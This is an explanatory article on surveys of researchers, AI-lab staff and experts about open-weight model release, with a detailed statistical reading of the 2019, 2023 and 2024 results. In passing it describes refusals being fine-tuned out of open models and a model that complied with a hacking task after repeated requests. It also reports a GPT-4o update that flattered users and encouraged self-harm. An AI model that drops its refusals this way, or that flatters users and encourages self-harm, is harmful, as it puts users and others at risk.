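# Surveys of AI Experts, Lab Staff and the Public on Releasing Powerful Model Weights

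## What open-weight release is and what surveys ask about it

Since 2019, researchers and polling firms have surveyed AI researchers, governance specialists, employees of leading AI companies and the general public about the decision to let anyone download a powerful AI model. Some developers allow this, while others keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. The surveys differ a good deal in whom they reached and what they asked, and their results are hard to interpret without knowing what downloading a model involves and why a company might hesitate to allow it.

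### Weights, APIs and the word "open"

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers, puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the network examples, measure how wrong each prediction is, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. Later rounds of training teach the model to answer helpfully and to refuse some requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. The weights store the results of all this training. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

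An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), where the customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. Bengio and colleagues list several more steps between total secrecy and total openness. Some companies offer the model only inside an app. Some let API customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Some releases go further than open weights and include the training data and code, with or without limits on use. Most of the debate is over the step from API access to downloadable weights.

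Most surveys call the release of model weights "open-sourcing". The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires releasing the code and the information about training data used to produce the weights. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the required information about training data. Survey-writers have used the term more loosely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied it to any model that its developer makes publicly and freely available, whatever the licence, and co-author Jonas Schuett led the 2023 expert survey on lab practices. In questionnaires from that period, "open-source" can usually be read as "open-weight".

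Licences can forbid particular uses of downloaded weights, but developers have little means of enforcing these bans. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main chatbot models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from the file-sharing site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI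 could have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch. Hosting sites can delete a file, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again.

A company that withholds its weights this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot undo their release. Even developers who favour release accept this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of the problem. It was written for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models.

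Releasing weights also weakens safeguards. Many API providers use filters to block dangerous requests and answers, but someone running the model at home can leave the filters out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but a user can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models in this way. They argue that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the work tedious. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Often, no fine-tuning is needed. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when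 testers repeated the request a few times.

A developer might instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to unlock. Filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, but one such attempt on gpt-oss did not work. It is also unclear whether filtering can separate harmful skills from useful ones in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders share skills.

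The developer also cannot see or stop what people do with the model once the weights are on their machines. By contrast, a company that serves its model through an API can check who its customers are, notice that one keeps asking for malware, and close the account.

None of this proves that release does much harm, since users also get around the safeguards on closed models, and thieves could steal closed weights. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware that Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many specialists therefore argue about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. This standard is sensible but hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can create a large risk even if each one adds an acceptably small amount.

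### What release makes possible

Some research requires access to a model's weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it computes, is difficult through an API that returns only answers, and AISI relies on open weights for part of its safety work. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims without asking permission, although they cannot reproduce the model without the training data.

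Local use matters most to people who cannot or will not send their data to a foreign company's servers. A hospital can keep its records on site. In an example from Mozilla, farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Groups can also fine-tune a model to speak their language when no large company is interested in it.

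Open-weight models can also cost less to use. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. An organisation that runs the model itself may save less. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, the most common complaint about open models, at 27%, was the cost of infrastructure and computing.

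The argument about power is that if a few firms hold the best models behind APIs, they decide who may use them, at what price and with whose values built in. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, points to the US Commerce Department order that forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, cutting off everyone who depended on them. A downloaded copy would have kept running. But Landay says open weights still leave the "same concentration of power, different flag" if the training data and methods stay secret.

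### What "powerful" now covers

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a general index of AI ability. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Closed models had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). In hacking, the lag was six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Both estimates compare released models, and companies may have had stronger ones in private.

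For a sense of that level, Epoch AI also reported that GLM 5.3, a later Z.AI model, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. People who answered a survey in 2023 knew GPT-4 as the state of the art, and those asked about future systems had to imagine them.

### Five questions that sound alike

Surveys on this subject have asked about five separate things.

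- Should researchers share the models they train? This concerns a habit of science, like publishing data, and covers small models as well as large ones.
- Should a company release a powerful model only after showing that doing so is safe? The 2023 expert survey asked about this. A yes shifts the burden of proof to the company but involves no law.
- Should the law ban some releases? Here the respondent has to trust a government to draw the line and enforce it.
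- How much risk does keeping weights closed remove? This calls for an estimate, and a person can make one without favouring any policy.
- Does the public approve? Pollsters, as in a 2023 poll of voters, put the matter to people who may never have heard of model weights, so they have to explain the issue in the question itself.

Ines, an invented respondent, trains models to read chest X-rays at a university hospital. She strongly agrees that researchers should share trained models, because other hospitals need to check hers. She also agrees that a company should have to show that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, because that model, unlike hers, might help someone break into a bank. She opposes a legal ban because she doubts that legislators could write a threshold that would spare her work, and she expects foreign developers to ignore the ban. She says closed weights remove "a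 little" risk, because she expects a downloadable model of similar skill to appear within months. When a pollster asks whether she approves of companies open-sourcing powerful AI, she says no, because the pollster hasn't mentioned testing.

Ines's answers are consistent because they concern different models, different decision-makers, and different ways of enforcing the decisions. One could ask why a company should have to prove anything if closing its weights removes only a little risk. She can reply that a few months' warning helps the people who must repair vulnerable software, and that a safety test costs little compared with the training run. Others would weigh this differently. But a newspaper could accurately quote her answer on sharing under a headline that scientists want AI open, and her answer on safety tests under a headline that they want it closed.

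### How to read a result

The sampling frame is the list of people from which researchers choose whom to invite. A list of authors at a machine-learning conference, for example, excludes engineers who never publish. The response rate is the share of those invited who answered. If 2,000 people get an email and 400 reply, the rate is 20%, and the result describes the whole list only if the other 1,600 would have answered in much the same way. The replies alone cannot show whether they would have, and people with strong views on a subject may be more likely to respond.

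Many of these surveys use an agreement scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) through "neither agree nor disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (2), and report the mean. A divided group can have the same mean as a group in which nobody disagrees. If five of ten people strongly agree, two somewhat agree and three strongly disagree, the mean is (10 + 2 − 6) / 10 = 0.6. If six somewhat agree and four neither agree nor disagree, the mean is also 0.6. Researchers usually leave "I don't know" answers out of the calculation, so a mean of 0.6 could also come from a survey in which half the respondents gave that answer.

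The margin of error measures how far a survey percentage could differ from the true one by chance. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If answers are evenly split, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 10 with 100. The margin on the difference between two groups of 500 from the same poll is about 6 points, so a 4-point gap between men and women may be due to chance. The formula assumes a random sample. Researchers who survey experts often choose them for their knowledge instead (a purposive sample), and the margin has no clear meaning for such a group. The margin also doesn't account for errors caused by leading questions or by people refusing to take part.

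## Machine-learning researchers on sharing trained models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but declined to release the full version, saying people might use it for "malicious purposes". It released a paper with a small version of the model, larger versions over the following months, and the complete model in November. This was a new way to publish machine-learning research, and people in the field disagreed about whether the danger justified it.

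Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while the largest GPT-2 model was still private. They contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (17%) responded. Those who did not respond may have held different views. The results appeared in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Much of the questionnaire covered other subjects, such as military work and trust in governments, but one question was about sharing the products of research and another was about discussing possible harms before publishing.

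### How openly to share a trained model

Zhang and colleagues listed seven things that a research project can produce: a high-level description of the methods, a detailed description, the results, the algorithms, the code, the training data and the trained model. Each respondent rated three of the seven, chosen at random. The trained model corresponds to model weights, and anyone who receives it does not have to train it again from the code and data.

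Respondents chose among six answers, scored from 0 to 5. These are the answers for the trained model, with the strongest at the top.

| Answer | Score | Share | This answer or a stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must be shared every time | 5 | 22% | 22% |
| Researchers need a very strong reason not to share | 4 | 31% | 53% |
| Researchers are encouraged to share | 3 | 27% | 80% |
| It's preferred that researchers share, but not paramount | 2 | 11% | 91% |
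| It's completely up to the researchers | 1 | 8% | 99% |
| It doesn't matter | 0 | 1% | 100% |

Another 1% left the item blank, and rounding accounts for the extra point.

Of the researchers surveyed, 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time. Between two-thirds and three-quarters said the same of the results and of a detailed description of the methods, but only 27% did for code, 22% for the trained model and 16% for training data. Zhang and colleagues describe the trained model as the lowest, although training data came lower on this measure. The two had almost the same average rating, about 3.5.

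Four in five researchers wanted at least to encourage sharing models, but only 22% said it should happen every time. That answer allows no exceptions, even for a model that was trained on patients' scans, paid for by a company, or useful to spammers. The next strongest answer allows such exceptions if the reason is strong enough.

The dispute over GPT-2 was about whether OpenAI's reason for withholding the model was good enough. A respondent who chose "a very strong reason" could have thought that OpenAI was right or that it was exaggerating, so these answers don't show how many respondents supported OpenAI.

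The six answers also measure only how strong a duty to share people felt, from none to absolute. The weakest was "it doesn't matter", so nobody could answer that researchers should keep a model to themselves. A person who thought some models too dangerous to post had to choose "completely up to the researchers", or perhaps "a very strong reason".

The researchers also did not name a model or a level of ability. Conference authors in 2019 probably thought first of their own work, which for most of them would have been something harmless to share, such as an image classifier or a translation system. It would be a stretch to apply their answers to the systems that companies were selling a few years later, or to GPT-2 itself.

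If all 524 respondents rated three of the seven items each, about 225 people rated the trained model. The true figure may be lower, because some people skipped questions. Only 430 answered an earlier question about the challenges of governing AI, and if the same number answered the one on sharing, about 184 rated each item. In either case, the 95% margin of error on the 22% is between 5 and 6 points. The gap between 22% and 84% is well beyond that margin, but the margin is too large to rank the trained model against code or training data with any confidence.

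Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference on sharing between respondents in academia and those in industry, but the comparison is weak because the groups were small. On the question about governance challenges, 322 respondents worked in academia and 118 in industry, with a few counted in both groups. Three-sevenths of each group is about 138 and 51 people per item. At those sizes, the gap in the share choosing "every time" would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The result makes a very large difference between academia and industry unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

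### Discussing harms before publishing

For the other question, respondents said how far they agreed that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review". Zhang and colleagues defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Of the respondents, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed. The remaining 41% includes people who disagreed, were neutral or had no answer.

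The definition of pre-publication review requires a discussion but leaves the outcome open, so the 59% figure doesn't strengthen the case for keeping powerful models closed. A laboratory could seriously discuss the ethics of a paper for an afternoon, publish everything including the weights, and still meet the definition. The discussion also covers much more than misuse of a model. It would include a dataset of faces collected without consent or a hiring algorithm that disadvantages women, and many papers that raise such problems come with no model anyone would want to download.

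Some people must have wanted both sharing and review. Since the researchers assigned the items at random, the people who rated the trained model should resemble the rest of the sample. About 80% of them wanted researchers at least encouraged to share it, and 59% of the sample wanted review. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 80 + 59 − 100 = 39% would belong to both, treating review as a step toward sharing. Sampling error could move that figure by several points, but not close to zero.

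A review that could never block a publication would be pointless, so anyone who wants serious discussion should probably expect it to stop some publications. But the discussion could also lead a laboratory to delay a paper, leave out a detail, add a warning or release a model in stages. In 2020, the year after the survey, NeurIPS required authors to submit statements about the impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them. NeurIPS receives thousands of submissions a year, so this review blocked very few of them.

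It also matters who does the reviewing. In the question, this was the institution that did the research. The same respondents were wary of governments. They rated how far they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust"). The government of the country where they worked averaged 1.33 and the US government 0.94, while non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN scored above 2. If the question had proposed a government office with the power to block publication, support might well have fallen below 59%, but respondents were not asked about that.

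Support for review was higher among respondents who said they were familiar with AI safety research and among those who wanted the field to give it more priority. The questionnaire described AI safety broadly, as work on making systems robust, trustworthy and responsive to their operators' intentions. Only 3% of respondents had never heard of it, 15% called themselves very familiar with it, and 68% wanted it to have a higher priority. Learning about safety may have persuaded some people that publication can do harm, or, just as plausibly, people who were already cautious may have taken an interest in safety. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

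### University College London's survey in 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that later surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for predictions, such as when machines will pass some milestone or how likely a catastrophe is. Partly in response, they ran their own survey at University College London to learn what researchers valued and what worried them. Among many other topics, they asked about open-source models.

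The survey team found its participants through arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. It collected the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 articles on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language, posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the 7,595 questionnaires started, 5,318 were finished and 4,260 were used in the analysis. The published response rate of 7.6% matches the number started, while the 4,260 analysed are about 4.3% of those invited.

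These respondents are a broader group than the 2019 conference authors. The sampling frame included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology, as well as people who build models. Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. A quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English.

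Respondents rated how far they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and most agreed. The paper's text gives no exact figure, and only a chart shows the split between mild and strong agreement. The result also drew little attention. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which first presented the survey, came with a list of thirteen findings, none about open-source models.

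O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open-source" undefined because its meaning is contested, and they warn that the answers depend on what each respondent took it to mean. Some will have meant downloadable weights, while others may have meant the Open Source Initiative's stricter standard, which also covers training data. The second group could have been large, since these researchers cared a good deal about data. One in four thought AI companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted some constraint, either explicit permission or a way to opt out. Respondents with that concern might want open-source models chiefly to see what data they were trained on, which weights alone would not show.

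"Advanced" had no definition either. A linguist who uses a small language model to tag old newspapers and an engineer who trains very large ones could have had different systems in mind. The word at least suggests that the question was not about the respondent's own small classifier, whereas the 2019 question gave no such indication.

A majority also agreed with the other statement under the same heading, that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The respondents were mostly academics, and their support for open-source models may reflect opposition to control by a few companies. But O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how many people agreed with both statements, and a researcher could want open models because they are easier to study.

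Some of the same respondents worried about misuse, which is the usual argument against release. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% gave answers about malicious use and a further 9.9% about incorrect or inappropriate use. Only 3.9% named the concentration of power in a few companies. Support for openness was higher than one might expect if people had based their position on open models on their greatest fear. Perhaps many of them thought that bad actors would get capable models anyway, or perhaps they didn't connect the two questions, which the survey never asked them to do.

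Two-thirds also thought that AI's creators should be responsible for what their systems do once they are in use. That is hard to reconcile with open release, because developers cannot control how released models are used. A strict rule of this kind would give companies a good reason to keep their weights private. Someone who held both views would need to limit the developer's responsibility, for instance to harms it could have foreseen before release. The survey's agree-or-disagree questions did not let respondents specify such a limit.

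Although respondents supported open models, four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew's April 2025 article *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The article notes that the survey took place before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The 2019 and 2024 surveys can't establish a trend in support because they asked different groups different questions. The first asked how strong a duty researchers have to share a trained model, and the second asked whether advanced models should be open-source. In both years, more people leaned towards openness than away from it when the question set no conditions. GovAI's *New Survey* describes a 2023 survey in which a smaller group, chosen for their expertise, rated 50 statements about what companies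 trying to build human-level AI should do. The statement on open-sourcing required the company to show first that release was safe.

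## The 2023 expert survey on open-sourcing powerful models

In spring 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said they aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Such companies had no agreed practices for handling the risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that works on AI policy, surveyed experts to find out which practices they already supported. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

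### How the researchers built the survey

The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The researchers invited 92 people and 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%. They chose sectors (AI companies, universities, civil society and a mixed remainder), then organisations in each sector, then experts in each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. The sample was purposive, drawn from the small field of AI safety and governance, and very different from the conference authors surveyed in 2019. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. GovAI lists the 33 who agreed to be named, including Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting site Hugging Face.

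Respondents first read some definitions. The researchers defined an "AGI lab" as a company with the stated goal of building AGI, and they also counted Microsoft and Meta because both trained very large models too. Meta's inclusion matters for the question of open-sourcing because it had just shared the weights of its best language model with outside researchers, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept theirs private. The researchers did not define "powerful" or "open-source".

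The 50 statements came from four sources: practices some labs already followed, such as assessing risks before a release; plans labs had announced, such as hiring outside auditors; proposals in the research literature, such as reporting accidents; and conversations with experts and colleagues. Nearly all had the form "AGI labs should do X". Respondents answered on the agreement scale or chose "I don't know".

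The survey had thirty compulsory statements, including the one on open-sourcing, and twenty optional ones. All 51 respondents therefore answered the open-sourcing statement, while each optional statement got between 36 and 39 answers. Respondents gave 2,285 answers in total, about 45 each. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement, which is long enough for a specialist to recognise a familiar idea and react to it, but not to work out what would count as proof that a release is safe.

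Twenty-one of the people invited attended an online workshop on 5 May, while the survey was still open, to discuss how the field could establish best practices. Some may have filled in the questionnaire after hearing other attendees' views.

### Statement 37 and its answers

According to statement 37, AGI labs "should not open-source powerful models" unless they "can demonstrate that it is ...". The number comes from the paper's appendix, which lists the statements in order of mean agreement, so it is also the statement's rank.

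| Answer | Score | People | Share | Score × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 29 | 56.9% | 58 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 14 | 27.5% | 14 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 1 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree | −1 | 6 | 11.8% | −6 |
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 1 | 2.0% | −2 |
| I don't know | none | 0 | 0.0% | none |
| Total | | 51 | | 64 |

Of the 51 respondents, 29 strongly agreed and 14 somewhat agreed, a total of 43 (84.3%). The scores add up to 58 + 14 + 0 − 6 − 2 = 64. Nobody chose "I don't know", so the mean includes all 51 respondents and is 64 / 51 = 1.25.

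The survey had so few respondents that one person's answer could noticeably change a statement's mean score. If the single respondent who strongly disagreed had strongly agreed instead, the total would have risen by 4 and the mean by 0.08. Small differences between statements' mean scores are therefore not very informative.

### How it compares with the other 49

The 84.3% agreement rate is typical of this survey. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the average score was 1.39. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, though more respondents agreed with it than disagreed.

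The statement on open-sourcing had a disagreement rate of 13.7%, three times the average. Only two statements had higher rates, one saying that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones (16.2%) and the other that labs should let researchers from other labs scrutinise powerful models before deployment (15.4%). Both were optional, and six people disagreed with each. Among the compulsory statements, the most disagreed with were the one on open-sourcing and one saying that labs should treat significant updates like new models, with seven people disagreeing with each.

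The answers on open-sourcing had a variance of 1.19, the second highest of the 50 items. Variance measures how spread out the answers are.

It helps to set it beside the survey's other statements about how to release a model, and beside the most popular statement of all.

| What labs should do, in short | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Disagree | I don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
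| Assess the risks of powerful models before deployment | 47 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Deploy powerful models in stages | 25 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Not open-source powerful models without showing it is safe | 29 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Strongly consider API-only deployment | 23 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.19 |

The open-sourcing statement ranks 20th of the 50 by the share of people who strongly agreed, but 37th by mean score. Most supporters strongly agreed, and the low mean rank comes from the seven people who disagreed. If those seven had answered "neither", the mean would have been 72 / 51 = 1.41, slightly above average. The statement on staged deployment, which means starting with few users and uses and adding more as confidence in the model's safety grows, has a higher mean although fewer people strongly agreed with it.

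API-only deployment had the lowest mean of the four, even though its wording was milder. Of the 51 respondents, 39 agreed (76.5%). Excluding the four who said they didn't know, the rate is 83%, close to that for open-sourcing. The statement was that labs should "strongly consider" deploying powerful models only through an API, so a lab that considered this and then published its weights would have complied. Schuett and colleagues regret the wording and suspect that a plain "should" would have drawn even less support. That makes sense because the open-sourcing statement lets a lab release its weights after showing that this is safe, while an API-only rule has no such exception.

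Nobody disagreed that labs should take extensive measures to assess risks before deploying a powerful model, and only one person was neutral. So at least six of the seven people who rejected the open-sourcing statement supported risk assessment before deployment. They must have objected to something else in the rule, but the researchers did not ask for reasons. Some may have thought that critics should have to show that a model is dangerous before a lab has to show that it is safe. Others may have thought that nobody can prove a model safe, so the rule amounted to a ban. One or two may have opposed releasing the weights of powerful models under any conditions, and so objected to the exception.

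### Were the statements too general?

Respondents strongly agreed that labs should put safety restrictions on powerful models (1.80) but agreed less strongly with the statements on staged deployment, API access and open-sourcing. Schuett and colleagues suspect the main reason is that these three statements were too general, because the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances.

This explanation is plausible for staged deployment and API access. It fits open-sourcing less well, because that statement already allows a lab to release a model if it can show that doing so is safe. People who think "it depends" would also tend to choose "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know", and only one of the 51 respondents did. Fourteen other statements had one such respondent or none, and all fourteen are among the fifteen with the highest mean agreement. Respondents were about as decided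 on open-sourcing as on the most popular practices, but they did not all take the same side. This looks more like real disagreement than confusion about a vague statement.

The researchers also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement across the survey as a whole. Both effects are possible. When a vague statement recommends something almost everyone likes, such as assessing risks, each reader can imagine a version that suits them, but when it restricts something some people value, readers can imagine a case where the restriction would do damage.

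In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should review their research internally for potential harms before publishing it. In 2019, 59% of the conference authors surveyed had agreed with pre-publication review. Most of the 2023 respondents worked on AI risk, so the difference can't show that opinion in the field changed.

### What a respondent endorsed by agreeing

Respondents who agreed with the statement accepted that a lab should, by default, keep a powerful model's weights private if it has no good evidence about whether releasing them is safe, and that it is the lab's job to produce that evidence. Just over half of the 2019 respondents had accepted the opposite default, that researchers should share a trained model unless they have a very strong reason not to, but they were asked about trained models in general.

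Agreeing that labs should not release a model "unless" they can show it is safe also does not strictly imply that they should release a model they have shown to be safe. Someone who wanted every powerful model kept private for commercial or military reasons could consistently agree. Most respondents probably took the statement to mean that safe releases are fine, though, since that is how "unless" works in ordinary speech.

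Most of the practical questions remain open, including how safe "sufficiently safe" is. One respondent might think that a lab can meet the standard by spending two weeks testing whether its model gives useful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Another might think that the tests must also cover a version whose refusals someone has trained away, and that no lab can yet show such a version to be safe. If both ticked "strongly agree", the table would record the same answer for each, although the first would have approved of most of the open releases of the time and the second would have approved of none.

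The statement also doesn't specify whether the lab itself, an outside auditor or a government office would judge the evidence. Respondents generally favored outside auditors, with a mean of 1.80 for audits of models before deployment. They were much less keen on involving the state, with a mean of 0.90 for notifying a state body before deploying a powerful model. So it would be a mistake to cite the 84.3% as support for a licensing law. Schuett and colleagues describe a path in which companies try out practices, the best become customary, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. They designed the survey mainly to help with the second step, although they also invite regulators to use the findings.

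The researchers also did not specify a time frame. They acknowledge that some respondents may have been thinking of the present, others of three to five years ahead, and others of the approach of AGI. Someone who considered every 2023 model harmless could therefore agree with the statement as a rule for later models.

Responses to other statements in the questionnaire hint at what people were picturing. Of the 39 who answered an optional statement about tracking all copies of the weights of powerful models, 30 agreed and one disagreed. Of the 38 who answered an optional statement about checking customers' identities before letting them use powerful models, 33 agreed and nobody disagreed. Of all 51 respondents, 50 agreed that labs should put appropriate restrictions on powerful models after deployment, for instance on who can use them and how. A lab can do none of this reliably once anyone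 can download the weights. Read literally, these statements rule out the open release of powerful models more firmly than the one about open-sourcing, which allows exceptions, yet almost nobody disagreed with them.

At least six of the seven opponents of the open-sourcing statement must have agreed with the statement on restrictions after deployment. They may have thought that the "appropriate" restrictions for an open model were few or none. More likely, I think, they pictured a chatbot on a company's own servers when they read the restrictions statement and a downloadable model when they read the open-sourcing one. Few people would notice the conflict in 15 seconds.

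### The open models of spring 2023

In their introduction, Schuett and colleagues cite three powerful systems released in the preceding months: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's chatbot Bard and Meta's LLaMA. Only LLaMA was even partly open. Meta released it in February 2023 as a family of language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, and gave copies to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly, and hobbyists and university groups were soon fine-tuning them into chatbots. Older open models included BLOOM, which a large international collaboration of researchers released in 2022. Meta released Llama 2, which it offered for commercial use, in July 2023, about ten weeks after the survey closed.

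None of these open models came close to GPT-4. An expert reading "open-source powerful models" in April 2023 could have thought of LLaMA, a real case that many people considered fairly harmless, or imagined OpenAI posting the weights of GPT-4. It would have been much easier to show that LLaMA was safe enough to release than to show the same for GPT-4. The answers don't show which of the two each respondent had in mind.

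The gap has since narrowed. Özcan and colleagues recount that in early 2025 OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek each announced models that were similarly good at software development, and DeepSeek's was open-weight. Someone who agreed with the statement in 2023 might now agree more strongly, because the models can do more damage. Or they might have changed their mind, because a lab achieves less by keeping its weights private when people can already download a similar model. We can't tell from the 2023 answers which change would be more common.

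### Has anyone asked again?

No later survey is known to have repeated the statement, so there is no trend to report. The closest is a survey from autumn 2024 with the same lead researcher and agreement scale. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The 98 statements were about thresholds, which the researchers defined as points set in advance beyond which a system needs extra safety measures.

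One of the 98 statements was that there should be separate thresholds for open models, defined as models with broadly available weights. It was among the most disputed, with the third-highest standard deviation (0.945). Respondents from private companies leaned against it, with a mean of −0.417, and everyone else leaned in favour, with a mean of 0.515. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.4 to 1.45 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance alone. The groups seem to have been small, though, with probably 12 and 33 people, because the two means match −5/12 and 17/33 and the other means in the same comparison also fit those group sizes.

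Agreement with the statement on separate thresholds for open models does not update the 2023 result, because the 2023 statement had a clear direction and this one does not. A person could agree because they want stricter thresholds for open models, since nobody can recall them. Another could agree because they want lighter rules for open models, which help small companies and researchers.

The 2024 survey adds details that the earlier one left out. Respondents firmly rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments alone set them (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They also wanted accredited outsiders to check whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.28). They would presumably not accept a lab's own word when judging its case for releasing its weights.

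The experts also agreed that the limits of current tests make it hard to set and apply capability thresholds (1.21), and that it is unclear which safety measures would be adequate at a given level of capability (1.13). Support was fairly solid (0.97) for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, when a model crosses such a threshold. A safety case is close to what a lab would need to "demonstrate" that a release is safe.

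But the respondents were split on something like a strict rule, under which a company may not deploy a system that exceeds a risk threshold. The mean response was 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable methods for estimating risk. The question covered every kind of deployment, and the respondents were a broader group than the 51 experts surveyed in 2023, so the drop from 1.25 to 0.00 does not measure a change of opinion. It does suggest that some of the experts who accept a burden of proof in principle would hesitate over a rule that depends on risk estimates they don't trust.

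## Lab staff compared with academics and civil society

About half of the experts in the 2023 survey worked at the companies the survey asked about. Statement 37 was that AGI labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe, so these respondents were judging decisions their own employers might make. A company that sells access to closed models could also gain if its rivals had to keep their models closed. The 84.3% agreement would therefore be harder to interpret if lab staff had answered very differently from everyone else.

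### Answers by sector and gender

Respondents could select more than one sector. Twenty-five selected "AGI lab", 13 selected academia, and 13 selected a think tank or non-profit, which the researchers grouped as civil society. The published breakdown has only 11 academics and 11 people from civil society, probably because the researchers counted each person once. The remaining four respondents were in none of the three groups.

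| Sector | People | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI labs | 25 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Academia | 11 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Civil society | 11 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
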